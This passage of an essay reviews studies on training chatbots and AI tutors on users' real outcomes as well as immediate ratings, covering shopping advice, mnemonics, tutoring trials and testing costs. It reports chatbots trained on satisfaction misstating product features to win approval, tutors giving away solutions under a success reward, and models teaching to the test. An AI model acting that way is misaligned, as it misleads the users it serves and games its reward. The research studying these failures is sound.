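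The customer had one firm requirement, and the researchers scored the final choice against it. Buying nothing scored 0, and buying something that failed the requirement scored −1. If the purchase met the requirement, its score was the lowest price of any option that met it, divided by the price paid. For example, if a customer needs a television with 8K resolution and two models have it, at $1,438 and $1,860, buying the cheaper one scores 1 and buying the other scores 0.77.

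A large language model, Llama-3.1-70B, served as the customer, the world model and the judge, and produced 10,000 training comparisons for each kind of advice without any human feedback. With immediate feedback, the judge compared two conversations without information about how the purchases had turned out. With *partial hindsight*, it also had a record of whether the chosen product met the requirement. The table shows the results for one small chatbot, Llama-2-7B, in the online shop.

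| Training method | Feedback | Satisfaction (−1 to 1) | Score of the choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model | Immediate | 0.97 | −0.71 |
| Reward model | Partial hindsight | 0.41 | 0.18 |
| Direct preference optimization | Immediate | 0.95 | −0.51 |
| Direct preference optimization | Partial hindsight | 0.35 | 0.18 |

Customers of the chatbots trained on immediate feedback were almost perfectly satisfied, but they would have been better off buying nothing. In one conversation, such a chatbot recommended a $1,010 television as the cheapest with 8K resolution, although the product details did not list its resolution. The version trained with hindsight recommended the suitable television, priced at $1,438. Training on immediate feedback also raised satisfaction and led to worse choices in the restaurant and course settings.

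The world model did not have to be very good. When the researchers replaced it with the small chatbot's own original model, the average score with a reward model fell from 0.18 to 0.12, still far above −0.71.

#### A test with people

Liang and colleagues then recruited 200 people online to shop in an imaginary store with one of two chatbots based on Llama-3-8B. Participants rated the service once after deciding whether to buy and again after buyers learned whether their purchase met the requirement. Buyers could then return the item, and the researchers counted returns as regret.

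| Measure | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained with partial hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before the outcome (1–5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome (1–5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Score of the choice | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

A developer who looked only at the first ratings would have called the two chatbots equally good. The experiment also suggests that honest advice doesn't have to annoy people, since satisfaction dropped sharply among simulated customers but not among real ones.

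This is the best evidence that training on immediate impressions can harm the people who give them. But the harm was a bad purchase, which is different from a failure to understand, because a customer can buy the right television without learning anything about resolution. The requirement was also unambiguous, unlike most of what people want from an explanation.

It is also uncertain how well the simulated judge stands in for people. In a separate check, it agreed with the majority of 30 people in all ten scenarios, but with so few scenarios, the true rate of agreement could be as low as about 70%.

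Partial hindsight can also miss a bad answer, because raters see only the outcome of the choice they made. One customer needed a dishwasher with adjustable racks. Two models had them, at $770 and $950, but the chatbot trained with hindsight mentioned only the $950 one. The customer bought it, found that it met the requirement and had no reason to complain. Similarly, a reader who passes a test after reading answer A cannot know whether answer B would have taught them more.

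### Combining votes, ratings and learning

*A SMART Mnemonic Sounds like "Glue Tonic"* describes SMART, a model that writes memory aids for vocabulary. The data available for training it included how well students learned, as well as their choices and ratings, and the paper combines all three in a single estimate.

The method assumes that each memory aid has an unknown effectiveness $\theta$ between 0 and 1, which influences all three kinds of data. For learning, the chance that a student gives the right definition on any turn is

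$$p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(\alpha\theta+\beta)}}$$

and the student needs $1/p$ turns on average. A chance of 50% means two turns, and 80% means 1.25. Similar formulas connect $\theta$ to the choices and ratings. A Bayesian calculation then estimates every $\theta$, along with $\alpha$, $\beta$ and the other constants, from all the data together. In each pair, the memory aid with the higher $\theta$ became the preferred example for direct preference optimization.

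Students' choices alone gave a clear winner in 348 pairs, and the combined estimate supplied a winner for another 129 in which the votes were tied or missing. Compared with a model trained on only the 348 pairs, GPT-4 rated the resulting model's memory aids better for 28% of 500 test words and worse for 18%. When both methods used the same pairs, GPT-4's ratings showed no significant difference, so the gain came from having more training pairs.

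Learning probably had little influence on which memory aids won. The data contained almost three times as many votes as measurements of learning, and in pairs with at least three votes for one aid or the other, the winner under the combined estimate was nearly always the winner of the vote. Since votes and learning agreed no better than chance, the learning results can rarely have changed the winner. When a method assumes that all the evidence reflects one underlying quality, the most plentiful kind of evidence mostly determines the estimate. A developer who wants learning to count for more has to give it more weight.

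SMART shows how to use learning data in training, but not that doing so improves learning, because nobody tested whether students learned faster from the finished model. Two memory researchers compared its memory aids for 50 words with GPT-4's and rated the two about equally clear (3.10 and 3.17 out of 5). They rated a professional writer's memory aids clearer (3.64).

### Tutors trained on students' results

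Few studies of AI tutors measure learning. *Do LLM Tutors Actually Teach?* (Adak, Hazra and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 88 studies and found that 77 assessed the quality of the teaching, 10 measured how much people learned, and only one measured transfer or delayed retention. Training a tutor with real students is even harder than measuring learning in a study, because the model needs feedback on a very large number of replies, so developers usually train tutors on simulated students.

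*Training LLM-based Tutors to Improve Student Learning Outcomes in Dialogues* (Scarlatos, Baraniuk and colleagues, 2025) describes a small model trained to tutor. The researchers scored possible tutor replies half on a model's prediction of whether the student's next reply would be correct and half on a teaching rubric applied by GPT-4o, then trained the tutor on the better ones. The predicted chance of a correct student reply was 65% after the new tutor's messages, compared with 49% for GPT-4o and 45% for human tutors. But the same predictor was also used in training, GPT-3.5 played the students in the underlying dialogues, and no real student used the tutor. A correct next reply also shows performance but not necessarily learning, because an easy question can produce one without teaching anything.

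*StudentSim* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) trained a simulator on records from an online chess site to copy real people more closely. Versions adapted to individual players predicted 51% of their moves, compared with 23% for GPT-5.4 playing the same role. The researchers then rewarded a chess tutor when its advice led a shared version of the simulator to a better move. Competitive players found no misleading error in 90.5% of the trained tutor's replies, up from 75.7% before this training, and rated its guidance 3.31 out of 5, up from 2.99.

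The reward also directly penalized false descriptions of the board, which may explain much of the gain in accuracy. A deeper problem is that the simulator learned to follow good advice whether or not a real player would have. The mistakes it learned from came from real games, but an AI model wrote the advice and a chess engine supplied the corrected moves. Yang and colleagues did not test whether anyone's chess improved.

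Other researchers also worry about such shortcuts. *Simulated Students in Tutoring Dialogues* (2026) argues that nobody can tell whether a tutor developed with simulated students is reliable without first checking those students. Adak and colleagues list several ways simulated students can make a tutor look better than it is, including pretending to be confused and knowing the answer when a real student would not.

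#### Choosing the next problem

The strongest result comes from a tutor that used real students' work to choose practice problems. Chung, Zhang and colleagues tested it in a five-month Python course at ten high schools in Taipei (*Effective Personalized AI Tutors via LLM-Guided Reinforcement Learning*, 2026). All the students had the same lectures and the same kind of chatbot. Half received a fixed sequence of problems from easy to hard, while the rest received problems whose difficulty was chosen by an algorithm.

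The algorithm counted how many serious attempts a student needed for each problem, using a language model to exclude resubmissions that changed only typos or spacing. It used these counts to estimate the student's current skill, speed of learning and likely ceiling. It then simulated many sequences of problems and assigned the first problem in the best sequence.

The students with personalised sequences scored 0.15 SD higher in a supervised written exam without digital devices (95% interval roughly 0.02 to 0.28). The analysis covered 770 of the 1,047 participants, after exclusions for reasons such as dropping out or suspected cheating. Beginners gained 0.215 SD, while students with some Python experience gained almost nothing.

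The students with personalised sequences solved no more problems than the others, but they spent more time and made more attempts. This extra engagement statistically accounted for essentially the whole gain, although the researchers did not assign engagement at random and do not treat the causal link as proven.

The trial supports rewarding a tutor for choosing good practice, which is different from rewarding it for good explanations. The researchers also randomly varied the chatbot's teaching instructions, which made no significant difference to exam scores. All the versions withheld direct answers, so they differed from each other less than answers A and B about the medical test do.

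Explanations may still matter in other settings. *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (LearnLM Team and Eedi, 2025) reports a trial with 165 British students. Those supported by Google's LearnLM solved 66.2% of new problems on later topics, compared with 60.7% for those with human tutors alone. But Google had already tuned LearnLM to follow good teaching practice, and did not use the learning measured in the trial as the training reward.

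### How far ratings can stretch a few tests

Ratings can make a small number of tests more precise. Suppose a developer tests some readers of an answer and also collects ratings from a much larger random group who read it. The tested readers give a rating too, before their test. If their ratings are higher than the large group's, they may happen to be unusually good learners, and the developer can adjust for that:

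$$\text{estimated learning} = \bar{T} - k\,(\bar{R}_{\text{tested}} - \bar{R}_{\text{all}})$$

Here $\bar{T}$ is the average test score, the two $\bar{R}$ terms are average ratings, and $k$ is the number of test points corresponding to one rating point. If attractive headings raise everyone's rating by the same amount, both averages rise equally and the estimate stays the same. The method can therefore use ratings without being skewed by a bias that all raters share.

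If ratings and test scores correlate at $r$, even unlimited ratings can reduce the number of tests needed by at most a fraction $r^2$. A pretest gives a reduction of the same form, and the two reductions overlap if ratings and pretest scores both mainly reflect what readers already knew.

Ratings also cost money. Minimising the total cost for a given precision shows that they are worth buying only if the price of a rating, divided by the price of a test, is below

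$$\left(\frac{1-\sqrt{1-r^2}}{r}\right)^2$$

The table applies both formulas to the earlier example, in which a test costs $4 and detecting a difference of 0.24 SD takes 273 readers per answer.

| Correlation of ratings with test scores | Largest possible saving | Tests needed per answer | Highest price worth paying for a rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 49% | 139 | $0.67 |
| 0.3 | 9% | 248 | $0.09 |
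| 0.1 | 1% | 270 | $0.01 |

At $16 an hour, 67 cents pays for two and a half minutes of a rater's time, which may be enough to read and rate a short answer. Nine cents pays for about 20 seconds. At low correlations, only free ratings, such as users' thumbs-up clicks, are useful. The developer would then have to test a random sample of the users who click.

Ratings save the fewest delayed tests when they are unrelated to learning, which is when a developer most needs the tests. In Asher and colleagues' feedback experiment, helpfulness ratings correlated with test scores at 0.26, which would reduce the number of tests needed by at most 7%. First attempts at practice problems correlated at 0.58 and could reduce it by up to 34%. A short exercise after an answer may therefore supplement a delayed test better than a rating does.

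Because the correlation is squared, ratings that reliably fell as learning rose would save as much testing as accurate ones. The developer would still need some tests to find out whether the correlation was positive or negative.

### Objections to rewarding learning

The most obvious objection is cost. OpenAI trained the InstructGPT reward model on about 33,000 prompts, and running a $2,184 delayed test on a pair of answers to each would cost about $72 million. But a reward model can be trained without a reliable result for every pair. With one reader per answer, a pair costs $8, and if the answers differ by 0.24 SD, the reader of the better one scores higher 57% of the time. The wrong results are random and average out over many pairs. The developer would still need a great many pairs, and test questions on every topic.

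A model rewarded for readers' test scores may learn to teach to the test. Adak and colleagues describe simulated training in which rewarding students' immediate success made a tutor give away more solutions. Removing the model's answer before the test and using new transfer questions that the model never sees would block the simplest ways to game the test. If the questions are varied enough, the best way to prepare readers for them is to teach the subject. Even then, the model has no incentive to preserve benefits the test doesn't measure, such as reassurance or curiosity, so another part of the reward has to cover them.

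Many users want an answer without a lesson. In one of the Taipei conversations, a student wrote "Please tell me the answer" and the chatbot asked what they had tried. That is reasonable in a course with an exam at the end, but it would irritate someone who had asked a chatbot to fix a spreadsheet. A developer should reward the outcome the user is trying to achieve, which for a spreadsheet is a working formula.

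Liang and colleagues' study also partly answers the charge of paternalism. They scored purchases against the customer's own requirement, and customers rated the more honest chatbot higher once they knew the outcome. Rewarding a chatbot for how much users learn is harder to defend when they haven't asked to learn, but the chatbot can ask whether they want to, or offer a study mode they can choose.

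A model that follows users' tastes can give them answers they like but that don't teach them what they need. Puech, Salakhutdinov and Bertsimas (2026), in *Online LLM Personalization from Pairwise Preferences Across Users*, developed a method that learns which of six teaching styles a student prefers, ranging from a concise cheat sheet to guiding questions. They tested it on simulated students' preferences and did not measure learning. A student who likes cheat sheets would keep getting them, even before an exam that requires more than a cheat sheet provides.

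Finally, an explanation teaches nothing if people stop reading it. Suppose 90% of readers finish answer A and gain 0.3 SD, while half finish answer B and gain 0.5 SD. Averaged over everyone who received each answer, A teaches slightly more (0.27 SD compared with 0.25). A developer should therefore let participants stop reading as they would at home, and include those who stop in the average. Adak and colleagues cite research showing a similar problem with a real product, in which long-term access to Khanmigo, Khan Academy's AI tutor, did not automatically lead students to use it for substantial tutoring. Ratings are useful here because they may show which answers people would abandon.

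### Which requests justify an outcome measure

The right measure depends on what the user will do with the answer.

| Request | Outcome to measure |
|---|---|
| Explaining a subject for an exam or a job | Delayed test with transfer questions |
| Helping with a decision, such as a medical procedure | Whether the choice fits the person's own needs, and whether they understand the main risks |
| Completing a task, such as fixing a program | Whether the result works |
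| Looking up a single fact | Whether the fact is correct |
| Writing a joke, a slogan or a birthday message | The user's rating |

Tests with human readers are justified only for the first two, and for the second only when a mistake would be serious. Automatic checks are cheaper and more reliable for testing whether a program works or a single fact is correct.

Tests are also easier to justify for questions that many people ask. Positive results for rare diseases are often false alarms, and the reason is the same for thousands of patients, whatever the disease. If 100,000 people ask about it, a $2,184 study of how best to explain it costs about two cents per person.
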